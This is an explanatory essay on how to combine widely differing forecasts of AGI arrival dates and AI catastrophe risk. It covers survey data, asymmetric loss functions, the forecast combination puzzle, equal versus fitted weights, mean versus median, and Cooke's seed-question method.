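# How to pool divergent forecasts of AI timelines and risk when errors cost unequally

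## The forecasts that disagree, and what an error costs

Forecast combination, or pooling, merges several forecasts of the same thing into one. People who have to act on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) need some version of it because the forecasts disagree widely. Estimates of when AI will outperform people at most mental work differ by decades, and estimates of the probability that such AI will cause a catastrophe differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. A ministry drafting rules or a foundation planning its grants has to settle on an estimate before anyone knows which forecaster was right.

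A country may plan for advanced AI in 2050 and get it in 2030, or prepare for 2030 and then wait another twenty years. These errors cause different problems, and one may be much more harmful than the other. Writers on the subject disagree about how to average the forecasts, and about whether the difference in harm should change the forecast itself or only the plans based on it.

### How far apart the dates are

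A single predicted year, such as 2040, is a *point forecast*, and it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A *probability distribution* does, by spreading the forecaster's belief across all the possible years, usually with some left over for "never". It is easiest to read cumulatively, as the chance that the event will have happened by a given date. A *percentile* is the date that matches a given chance, so the 20th percentile is the date by which the event has a 20% chance of having happened. The 50th percentile is the *median*, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. "Median" also means the middle answer in a group, so "the median expert's median date" uses the word in both senses.

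The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects such forecasts every month from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this survey, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

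The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 median without its condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation between the last two dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This estimate is rough because each of the four original figures is a group median, and no single expert necessarily gave all four. Even so, removing the condition moves the median about seven years later, before any forecasts are pooled.

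The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its members forecast their own milestones, chiefly the Automated Coder, which is the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had published their previous medians only three months before. In August the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, who gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so his median is somewhat earlier than January 2030.

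Part of the gap arises because an Automated Coder is narrower than AGI as LEAP defines it. The AI Futures Project's closer equivalent is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If anything, this requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, though it has no cost limit and doesn't require a panel to agree. A reader commenting on the project's August post quoted Kokotajlo's median for it as November 2028, more than twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors condition their forecasts on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

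*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists expected arrival years for transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans and without human help. The earliest is 2027, from two well-known essays and scenarios of rapid progress. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave 2032 as of April 2026, two models based on computing power gave 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gave 2047.

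Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition and the same information. Colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, built a model together, yet their April medians for one milestone were two years apart. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public the same question about a published measurement only a few years out. They forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The median superforecaster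 said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### How far apart the risks are

Forecasts of catastrophe vary even more widely. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists in various fields estimated threats to human survival. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. These estimates were made shortly before the release of ChatGPT and shouldn't be taken as current opinion. The gap extended beyond AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the results, puts the median specialist's estimate of the risk by 2100 from all threats combined at 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the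 median superforecaster.

When superforecasters assumed that AGI or something comparably powerful would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI more than quadrupled. The two groups may therefore have disagreed about risk partly because they disagreed about dates, and pooling their risk estimates also pools their beliefs about timing.

The same dependence appears in newer data. In LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, the chance was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, where AI can match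 or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Such a catastrophe could still leave most of humanity alive, so these figures do not update the 3% and 0.38% from 2022.

Individual forecasts vary more widely than group medians. Growiec and Prettner reproduce estimates of "p(doom)", usually the probability of human extinction this century, from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. Because such estimates tend to come from interviews, without an agreed definition, they are poorly suited to averaging, though they are decent evidence of how widely opinions vary.

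In 2022, the two tournament groups' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight, but both groups still treated AI as a priority for additional resources. Whether a gap between forecasts matters to a decision depends on how bad it would be to follow the wrong one.

### What an error costs

Ordinary words for errors in dates are ambiguous. Someone who "over-predicts" might have named too late a year or expected too much progress, and those are opposite mistakes. In a *too-late error*, the forecaster underestimates AI progress and names a date after the real one, so AI arrives sooner than planned for. In a *too-early error*, the forecast date falls before the real one, so AI arrives later than planned for. If AGI arrived in 2035, a forecast of 2050 would be too late by fifteen years, and a forecast of 2028 would be too early by seven.

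A *loss function* is a rule that says how much each size and direction of error costs. The plainest one charges the same for every year, whichever side of the truth the forecast falls on. Nothing requires it to be so even. Let *d* be the date in the plan and *t* the date on which AI really arrives, and let each year of too-late error cost *a* and each year of too-early error cost *b*. Then:

- loss = *a* × (*d* − *t*) when *d* is later than *t*
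- loss = *b* × (*t* − *d*) when *d* is earlier than *t*

The *cost ratio* is *a* divided by *b*. Suppose it is 3, with *b* set at one unit per year. A plan built on 2040 then loses 15 units if AI arrives in 2035 and 5 units if AI arrives in 2045. This example assumes for convenience that the loss grows in proportion to the error. A loss function can also curve, so that the tenth year of error does more damage than the first, or jump at a deadline.

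Since nobody knows *t* when making the plan, the usual method is to compare average losses, found by multiplying the loss for each possible date by the probability of that date and adding the results. For example, suppose the drive to an airport takes 30 minutes on 60% of days, 60 minutes on 30% of days and 90 minutes on the other 10%. Missing the flight costs $600, whether by one minute or by forty, and the traveler counts each minute of waiting at the gate as a 50-cent loss.

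| Time allowed | Chance of missing the flight | Average cost of missing it | Average cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40% | $240 | $0 | $240 |
| 60 minutes | 10% | $60 | $9 | $69 |
| 90 minutes | 0% | $0 | $22.50 | $22.50 |

The traveler should allow 90 minutes, even while believing that the drive will probably take 30. The answer changes if missing the flight costs less, even though the road and the traveler's forecast stay the same. Suppose the airline moves latecomers to the next flight for $15, and the delay itself does no harm. Allowing 30 minutes then costs $6 on average and allowing 60 costs $10.50, so leaving early is no longer worth it.

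The equivalent for AI is the *planning date*, the date a decision-maker should act on after weighing the harm of being too early against the harm of being too late. It can differ from the date they think most likely and from their central estimate. It is much harder to find than a time to leave the house, because the traveler has driven the road before and knows the price of the ticket. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, and people who agree about the odds can still disagree about whether being a year too late is worse than being a year too early, let alone by how much.

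### The two questions

The disputes over how to use these forecasts are about two questions, and taking a side on one does not commit anyone to a side on the other.

One question is how to weight and average the forecasts. The tournament's median probabilities of extinction from AI were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Weighting the groups equally gives 1.69%, while giving superforecasters three times the weight of experts gives 1.04%. Sarma and colleagues note that there is no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' subject knowledge or superforecasters' forecasting skill matters more for AGI. Averaging probabilities, odds or dates can also give different answers from the same forecasts.

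Some forecasters already pool estimates this way within their own forecasts. Each author at the AI Futures Project weights three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, which extrapolate from the length of task AI can handle, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from company revenue. The model then combines the three into one distribution. The authors publish their final forecasts side by side rather than pooling them. One reader of the August post found this odd and wondered why they had not persuaded one another. Another replied that it was interesting in itself that three people with similar information expected quite different speeds.

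People also disagree about whether a combined forecast should account for the consequences of error. Some would build them into the forecast, so that a reader who plans on the published date is already protected, much as someone who believes the drive to the airport takes thirty minutes might tell a passenger ninety so that the passenger catches the plane. Others want the forecast to report only belief and would have each decision-maker account for the consequences afterward.

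The distinction is easy to miss because a date moved because one error is worse than another can look identical to a date moved because the forecaster's beliefs changed. In August Lifland set his dates later than the model's, partly to allow for undiscovered flaws in it, so he was correcting his beliefs. If he had moved them earlier because surprise is the worse mistake, readers would have seen only another median date and could not have told that it was a precaution. The same errors also don't matter equally to all readers. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept an identical forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. A date moved to suit the official would be wrong for the investor, but if the date isn't moved, the official has to work out the adjustment, and many officials never will.

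## The case for averaging everyone equally

The *equal-weight average* is the plain mean of all the forecasts. Someone who uses it doesn't have to decide whether AI researchers or superforecasters are the better judges of AGI. Statisticians have spent more than fifty years trying to improve on the plain mean, with much less success than they expected from the theory, in which weights fitted to each forecaster's skill should almost always be more accurate.

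On any question, the average forecast also has a squared error no larger than the expected squared error of a forecaster picked at random, even if the forecasters are biased or copy one another. This is because its squared error equals the forecasters' mean squared error minus the spread of their forecasts (their mean squared distance from the average), and the spread can't be negative. Suppose three people forecast 2030, 2040 and 2065, and the event happens in 2040. Their squared errors are 100, 0 and 625, which average about 242. The mean forecast, 2045, has a squared error of only 25, and the difference of about 217 is the spread. The average can still be worse than the best forecaster, who was exactly right in this example, but nobody knew in advance who that would be.

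### The best weights in theory

In 1969 J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger published a formula for the best weights to give two forecasts. It assumes that both forecasters are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions. The standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure the typical size of the first and second forecasters' errors. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is *r*, which is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

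The combined forecast puts a weight *w* on the first forecaster and 1 − *w* on the second. The weights add up to one because, as Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, explain, this keeps the combination unbiased when the individual forecasts are. The variance of its error, which for an unbiased forecast is the same as its average squared error, is:

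*V* = *w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. At the bottom its slope is zero:

2*w* *s*₁² − 2(1 − *w*)*s*₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*r* *s*₁*s*₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the Bates and Granger weight:

*w* = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

If *s*₁ = 1, *s*₂ = 1.5 and *r* = 0.5, the numerator is 2.25 − 0.75 = 1.5 and the denominator is 1 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 1.75, so the better forecaster gets a weight of 0.857. The error variance is then 0.964. With equal weights it is 1.19, about 23% higher. The percentage gap is smaller in years because variance is based on squared errors. If the better forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, the best combination is typically wrong by 9.8 years and the plain average by 10.9.

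The better forecaster alone has a variance of 1, so anyone who knew which of the two was better could beat the plain average by ignoring the other. In this example, knowing who is more accurate gives nearly all the benefit of using the formula's exact weights.

When both forecasters are equally skilled, the best weight is one half, whatever the correlation between their errors (short of a perfect one). When their skills differ and their errors are closely correlated, the formula can give the worse forecaster a negative weight. If *r* in the example rises to 0.8, the better forecaster gets a weight of 1.24 and the worse one gets −0.24. The two tend to be wrong in the same direction, the worse one by more, so subtracting part of the worse forecast cancels some of the better one's error. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that one weight turns negative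 once the correlation exceeds the smaller error size divided by the larger, which is 0.67 here.

The formula extends to any number of forecasters. If Σ is the matrix of their error variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones, the best weights are Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). For 20 forecasters, Σ contains 20 variances and 190 distinct covariances, all of which have to be estimated from the forecasters' past errors.

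### The forecast combination puzzle

On new questions, weights fitted to past errors are often less accurate than equal weights. Bates and Granger noticed this in their original paper. Five years later, Granger and Paul Newbold found that weights based on estimated correlations did poorly, and that forecasters would do better to ignore the correlations.

By the end of the 1980s the evidence was extensive. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 works on subjects from rainfall and company earnings to football results. In many of the studies, the simple average was the best method or almost the best. One was a forecasting competition in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues applied many methods to 1,001 economic series. The simple average was the more accurate of the two ways they tried of combining the methods. In a follow-up, *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and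 Winkler (1983) found that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made the choice of methods matter less. Clemen ended his review by asking why the simple average works so well, and under what conditions other methods work better.

Not all the early evidence favored equal averaging. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the unweighted average. But Clemen points out that their results supported the earlier advice to ignore correlations when setting weights.

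Stock and Watson gave the problem its usual name, the *forecast combination puzzle*, in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004). They forecast economic growth in seven countries with quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, using up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that projected growth from its own past. Combined forecasts often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, including the mean, adjusted least to each predictor's recent performance. If recent performance were a good guide, one would expect the opposite.

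Forecasts by people show a similar pattern. In 2013 Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested a range of combination methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the equal-weight average for economic growth or unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Simple methods have also stayed competitive with much more elaborate ones. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data in the M4 forecasting competition, a recent successor to the one with 1,001 series.

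### Why fitted weights lose accuracy

The formula gives the best weights when the true error sizes and correlations are known. In practice, people have to estimate these from a limited number of past outcomes, so the estimates are partly noise. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argued that this noise is enough to explain the puzzle. The equal-weight average avoids it because it doesn't require estimating any weights.

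In the two-forecaster case, any weight other than the best one increases the error variance by the squared distance from the best weight times the denominator of the Bates and Granger fraction, 1.75 in the example. Equal weights are always off by 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. A fitted weight may be right on average but is off by a different amount in each sample. If it is estimated separately from the forecasts it combines, it is more accurate than equal weights only when its standard error is smaller than 0.357.

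When the forecasters are closer in skill, that margin shrinks. If *s*₂ is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the best weight is 0.677, and a fitted weight with a standard error above 0.177 does worse than equal weighting. Estimates can easily be that uncertain. With 30 past outcomes, a true correlation of 0.5 will often be estimated anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64. In the original example, that range puts the weight on the better forecaster anywhere from 0.79 to 0.97, even if the forecasters' error sizes are known exactly.

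Claeskens and colleagues also point out that estimating the weights can bias the combination even if every individual forecast is unbiased. People usually estimate the weights from the same data that the forecasts rely on, so the weights and the forecasts are correlated.

They tested the explanation by running a million simulations for each setting, each with an artificial series, two forecasts of its next value, and 30 past values for estimating the weight. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the fitted Bates and Granger weight generally produced an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much better, fitting the weight reduced the variance by up to about 15%. So the plain average is a poor choice when forecasters differ greatly in accuracy and there is enough evidence to show which are better.

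A compromise is to estimate the size of each forecaster's errors but treat those errors as uncorrelated, as Smith and Wallis also recommended. The weight on the first forecaster is then *s*₂² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is 0.69 in the example. If the error sizes were estimated correctly, this weight would give a variance of 1.01 and achieve almost four-fifths of the possible gain.

Estimation noise is small in many economic data sets, so it can only explain the puzzle if the possible gain from using the best weights is small too. One reason for a small gain is that some outcomes are hard for everyone to predict. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, separates each forecaster's own error from unforeseeable shocks. The shocks don't change the best weights, but they add the same amount to the error variance of every combination, so the choice of weights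 matters less. If they add a variance of 4 to both forecasters in the example, the best weight is still 0.857. The variance is then 4.96 with that weight and 5.19 with the plain average, so the relative gain falls from 23% to 4.5%.

In Elliott's simulation, the best weights for three forecasters were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the common shocks were small, the plain average had a mean squared error 26% higher than the fitted combination's. When he quadrupled the shocks' standard deviation, the plain average became slightly more accurate, even though the fitted weights still gave the best forecaster about 0.75 on average. Fitted weights can therefore make one forecaster look much more valuable than the rest when favouring that forecaster would add almost no accuracy. Elliott expects this to matter more at longer horizons, where outcomes are usually harder to predict. Forecasts of AI decades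 ahead are an extreme case because they depend on future wars, investment and discoveries.

Changes in the world also weaken the case for fitted weights. If the best forecaster of one decade is not the best of the next, a longer record doesn't help much, because weights fitted to old outcomes suit conditions that no longer exist. This would be consistent with Stock and Watson's findings on unstable predictors.

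Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers test for it. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) simulated cases in which the best weight was 0.25 and compared the fitted combination with equal weights. At every sample size below 1,000, the standard test detected the fitted combination's advantage less than half the time. A study that finds no significant improvement over the average may therefore have too few outcomes to detect one. In their results, the puzzle disappears when researchers estimate the forecasting models and the weights in a single step. That method doesn't work for a panel of people, because their forecasts are already made. Anyone with too few outcomes to detect a better weight will also struggle to estimate it.

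### How many past questions fitted weights need

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, turn this trade into a rule. Call the number of forecasters *m* and the number of past outcomes *T*. Fitting weights means estimating *m* − 1 numbers, since the last weight is whatever brings the total to one. Under conditions that favor fitting, with unbiased forecasters and stable error sizes and correlations, the estimation noise raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*. Fitted weights are worth using only if:

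(loss with equal weights − loss with the best weights) / loss with the best weights > (*m* − 1)/*T*

Loss here means average squared error, including the part due to unforeseeable shocks. In the two-forecaster example the left side is 23%.

They looked at how large the gain tends to be in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists have predicted the American economy every quarter since 1968. They used its forecasts of real GDP up to the end of 2019 and took every group of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. The fitted combination always did at least as well as the average on the data used to fit the weights, as it must, but the average was more accurate on other data in about half of the groups.

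That is a draw, and the triplets overlap so heavily that they provide much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would. But a draw is enough reason to choose the average, because it requires no record of past forecasts. Three forecasters are also an easy case for fitted weights, because only two numbers have to be estimated from about 40 outcomes.

The survey also shows why the gains are small. The forecasters were similarly accurate, and for every pair with at least 40 quarters in common, the errors were positively correlated, usually strongly. Elliott and Liao generated random sets of correlations with these features, assuming also that no forecaster's best weight was negative. In the vast majority of sets, even perfectly known weights improved on the simple average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters and 100 past outcomes, the noise from estimating the weights outweighed the gain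 in nearly all sets, and with 200 outcomes it outweighed the gain in 90% of them.

The result depends on whether the best weights can be negative. In one of their simulations with seven forecasters and 100 outcomes, the plain average had a mean squared error of 1.43, compared with 1.50 for the fitted weights. When they allowed the best weights to be negative, the fitted weights did better, with an error of 1.40 compared with 1.47 for the average. Fitting weights can therefore be worthwhile when forecasters share errors in a complicated pattern and there is enough data.

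### Applying the rule to AI

Consider a panel of 20 people forecasting AI, and suppose that the best weights would improve on the average by the same 23% as in the example. The rule then requires 19 / 0.23, or about 82, past outcomes just to break even. The requirement rises with the size of the panel and falls with the size of the gain:

| Gain from the best weights | 2 forecasters | 7 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
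|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 4 | 26 | 82 | 428 |
| 10% | 10 | 60 | 190 | 990 |
| 5% | 20 | 120 | 380 | 1,980 |

For a long-range forecast, 23% is probably too high an estimate of the gain, given Elliott's result on unpredictable outcomes. If the true gain is closer to 5%, which Elliott and Liao rarely exceeded, a panel of 20 needs about 380 outcomes.

These must be comparable questions that all 20 people answered and that have since resolved. They should involve the same sort of error as the forecast in question, and their outcomes should be reasonably independent. Professional forecasters of GDP get a new outcome every quarter, so they would take just over 20 years to collect 82. AGI can arrive only once, so if 20 people updated their date for it every month for ten years, they would produce 2,400 forecasts and at most one outcome. No long-range AI milestone provides nearly enough outcomes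 to fit weights.

Panels such as LEAP ask many questions that resolve within a year or two, and a forecaster's record on those may be some evidence of their accuracy on dates decades away. But someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may not be good at predicting when AI will outperform professionals across the economy. The formula treats the two kinds of error as comparable and provides no way to test that assumption.

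The rule requires fewer outcomes if someone only wants to weight groups. Setting one weight between the average expert and the average superforecaster means combining two forecasts instead of twenty, so for a 23% gain the break-even point is only four or five outcomes. The approximation is poor for numbers that small, and long-range AI forecasts don't have even four outcomes. Still, the argument for equal weights is much stronger against fine distinctions between individuals than against a single broad distinction between groups.

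### When the median is better than the mean

Giving everyone equal weight still leaves a choice between the mean and the median. Making an extreme forecast more extreme changes the mean but not the median. Suppose five people forecast 2030, 2035, 2040, 2050 and 2200. The mean is 2071, later than four of the five forecasts, and the median is 2040. If the last person changes 2200 to 2500, the mean moves to 2131 and the median stays at 2040.

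The main reason to prefer the median for AI dates is that the answers have a long tail on the late side, and some people say "never", which has no date to average. The median is still a date as long as fewer than half the group say "never". It also protects against typing errors, misread questions and forecasters who exaggerate to pull the result their way.

Forecasters have disagreed from the start about whether to use the mean or the median. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton studied 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition. The mean was very close to the real weight, but Galton favored the median, which was within nine pounds of it. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers have since reached no consensus on which is more accurate for point forecasts. One study they cite found no significant difference, Stock and Watson found support for the mean, and other researchers recommend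 the median. In the M4 competition, a median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

The median discards information. With many independent, normally distributed errors, the median of 100 forecasts is only about as accurate as the mean of 64. The median can also jump when a group is split. If three people forecast 2030 and two forecast 2060, the median is 2030 and the mean is 2042. If one person then switches from 2030 to 2060, the median moves by thirty years and the mean by six. The mean is therefore the steadier summary for a small panel with two opposed camps, although it may be a date that nobody forecast.

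One intermediate method, the *trimmed mean*, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Another, the *winsorized mean*, replaces those extreme answers with the nearest remaining ones before averaging. In the example with 2200, both methods give about 2042 when applied to one answer at each end. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison by Victor Jose and Robert Winkler, who found both methods appealing, particularly when individual forecasts vary widely, as AI dates do. For a large panel whose answers have no extreme tail, the plain mean is usually good enough.

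### What the case assumes

Equal weights work well when the forecasters have similar skill. Most of the evidence comes from professionals and statistical models already selected for competence. Qian, Rolling and colleagues argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) that this selection partly explains why the simple average looks so robust. Adding a poor forecast can substantially change the average's accuracy. They also suspect some publication bias, since researchers have little reason to emphasize the simple average in studies where it did badly. An open online poll on AGI doesn't screen its participants this way, so it might be reasonable to discard the weakest forecasters before averaging the rest.

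Redundant forecasts can harm an average as much as poor ones. Elliott and Liao worked out the least favorable case for an equal average, assuming that all forecasters are equally skilled, no errors are negatively correlated and no forecaster's best weight is negative. In this case, a few forecasters have independent errors and the rest say nearly the same thing, so the best combination is an equal average of the independent few. In a simulation with two independent forecasters and six near-copies, the plain average had a mean squared error of 1.74, compared with 1.61 for weights fitted to 100 outcomes and 1.53 for an equal average of the best subset found by search. Elliott and Liao consider such an extreme case unlikely because people would notice the near-copies and ignore them, but copying may be harder to see in AI forecasts. For example, a panel that includes both Kokotajlo and Lifland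 partly counts their shared model twice.

The case also assumes that the forecasters have no large shared error. If everyone's date is ten years too late, the average will also be ten years too late, however many people contribute. Fitted weights that add up to one can't remove this error either, so a shared error is a reason to distrust the pooled date but doesn't favor one set of weights over another.

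Finally, nearly all of these results measure accuracy by squared error, which ignores the direction of the error. If errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the best weights and the best date to report may both be different.

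## The case for weighting forecasters by track record

A plain average gives the same weight to a forecaster who has been right for years and one who has usually been wrong, which can make the pooled forecast much worse if nobody has screened the panel. Suppose three people regularly forecast the dates of technical milestones, with typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) of two, three and six years. If their errors are unrelated, the plain average of their dates is typically wrong by 2.3 years, so using only the best forecaster's dates would be better. Weights based on their records reduce the typical error to 1.6 years, which is lower than that of any of the three alone.

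Estimation noise tends to wipe out this advantage when statisticians fit every weight and correlation from past data. Simpler methods lose less of it because they have fewer quantities to estimate.

### Weights from past errors

The simplest method ignores the correlations between forecasters. For each person, average the squared errors on past questions to get the mean squared error (MSE), then take its reciprocal. A person's weight is their own reciprocal divided by the sum of everyone's:

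*w*ᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / (1/MSE₁ + 1/MSE₂ + … + 1/MSEₘ)

The three forecasters have mean squared errors of 4, 9 and 36, so their weights are 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. These are the best possible weights only if the errors are uncorrelated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 2.1 years with these weights, 3.1 with the plain average and 2.0 for the best forecaster alone. Weighting still removes most of the error that the weakest forecaster adds to the plain average.

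Wang and colleagues describe several variants. Some count only the most recent outcomes, which helps when forecasters' relative skill changes but makes the weights noisier. Another raises each MSE to a power before taking the reciprocal. A power of zero gives equal weights, and higher powers give more weight to the most accurate forecasters. A power of one half would give weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 here.

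Another variant weights forecasters only by rank, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Elliott (2011) points out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that these weights fall just as steeply when the forecasters are almost equally accurate. In simulations by Elliott and Liao with four equally skilled forecasters and 100 past outcomes, rank-based weights had a mean squared error of 1.585, compared with 1.534 for the plain average. Weights based on past squared errors had a mean squared error of 1.536, so they added almost no error even though the forecasters did not differ in skill.

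### Shrinking the weights toward equality

Shrinkage moves each fitted weight part of the way back to an equal share. With *m* forecasters:

shrunk weight = *λ* × fitted weight + (1 − *λ*) × 1/*m*

*λ* runs from 0, which gives the plain average, to 1, which keeps the fitted weights unchanged. Setting it to 0.5 changes the three weights above to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error with these new weights is 1.8 years.

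Moving halfway from equal weights to the best weights achieves 75% of the possible reduction in squared error, and moving a fifth of the way achieves 36%. The first steps reduce error the most because the error curve flattens toward its minimum.

*λ* should increase as the track record gets longer. Wang and colleagues describe an approach by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler that treats the analyst's starting assumption about the forecasters' errors as if it were worth a certain number of past outcomes. If the assumption counts as 50 outcomes and the forecasters have a record of 10, the record gets one-sixth of the weight in estimating the pattern of errors.

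### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke's *classical method* creates a track record where none exists, by giving experts an exam. It works as follows:

1. The analyst collects "seed questions" from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each question, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
3. The analyst counts how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals between these percentiles. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above.
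4. A calibration score measures how well the counts fit these percentages, and an information score rewards narrow ranges.
5. The weight is the product of the two scores, scaled so that all weights add up to one. As *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains, an expert whose performance is below a set threshold gets a weight of zero.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the percentages at least as badly by chance. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of true answers in each interval, *p*ᵢ the expected share and *q* the number of seed questions. The analyst computes 2*q* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) and looks up the chance of a larger value in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the score falls very quickly as more answers land outside the expert's range:

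| True answers in the four intervals | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.002 |

Information scores usually vary much less than calibration scores, so calibration largely determines the weights. An expert can't earn a high weight by giving very narrow ranges that keep missing the true value.

Ten questions can expose gross overconfidence, since a well-calibrated expert has only about a 1% chance of four or more answers falling outside the range. But ten are too few to tell two decent experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

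Cooke and Louis Goossens compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 45 studies, and Cooke's scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that they scored the pools on the same seed questions that had set the weights, using the same product of calibration and information. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a fairer test on 33 newer studies, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and scoring the pools on the rest. Cooke's weights scored higher in 26. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since they were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights on the held-back questions. The results are still decent evidence that seed questions can identify useful experts when they resemble the question of interest.

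### Dropping some forecasters and averaging the rest

Subset selection uses track records only to decide which forecasters to include in the pool. The analyst calculates how accurate each possible group's simple average would have been on past questions, then keeps the most accurate group and weights its members equally.

Elliott and Liao found a theoretical reason for this in the case least favorable to the plain average, where a few forecasters are independent and the rest are redundant. Each redundant forecaster in effect averages all the independent forecasts and adds a mistake of their own. Redundant forecasters are as accurate as anyone else on the panel, but they contribute only the extra mistake, so their best weight is zero. The independent forecasters are equally accurate, so their best weights are equal. The plain average does worst when the redundant forecasters all add the same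 mistake, because their mistakes then can't cancel out.

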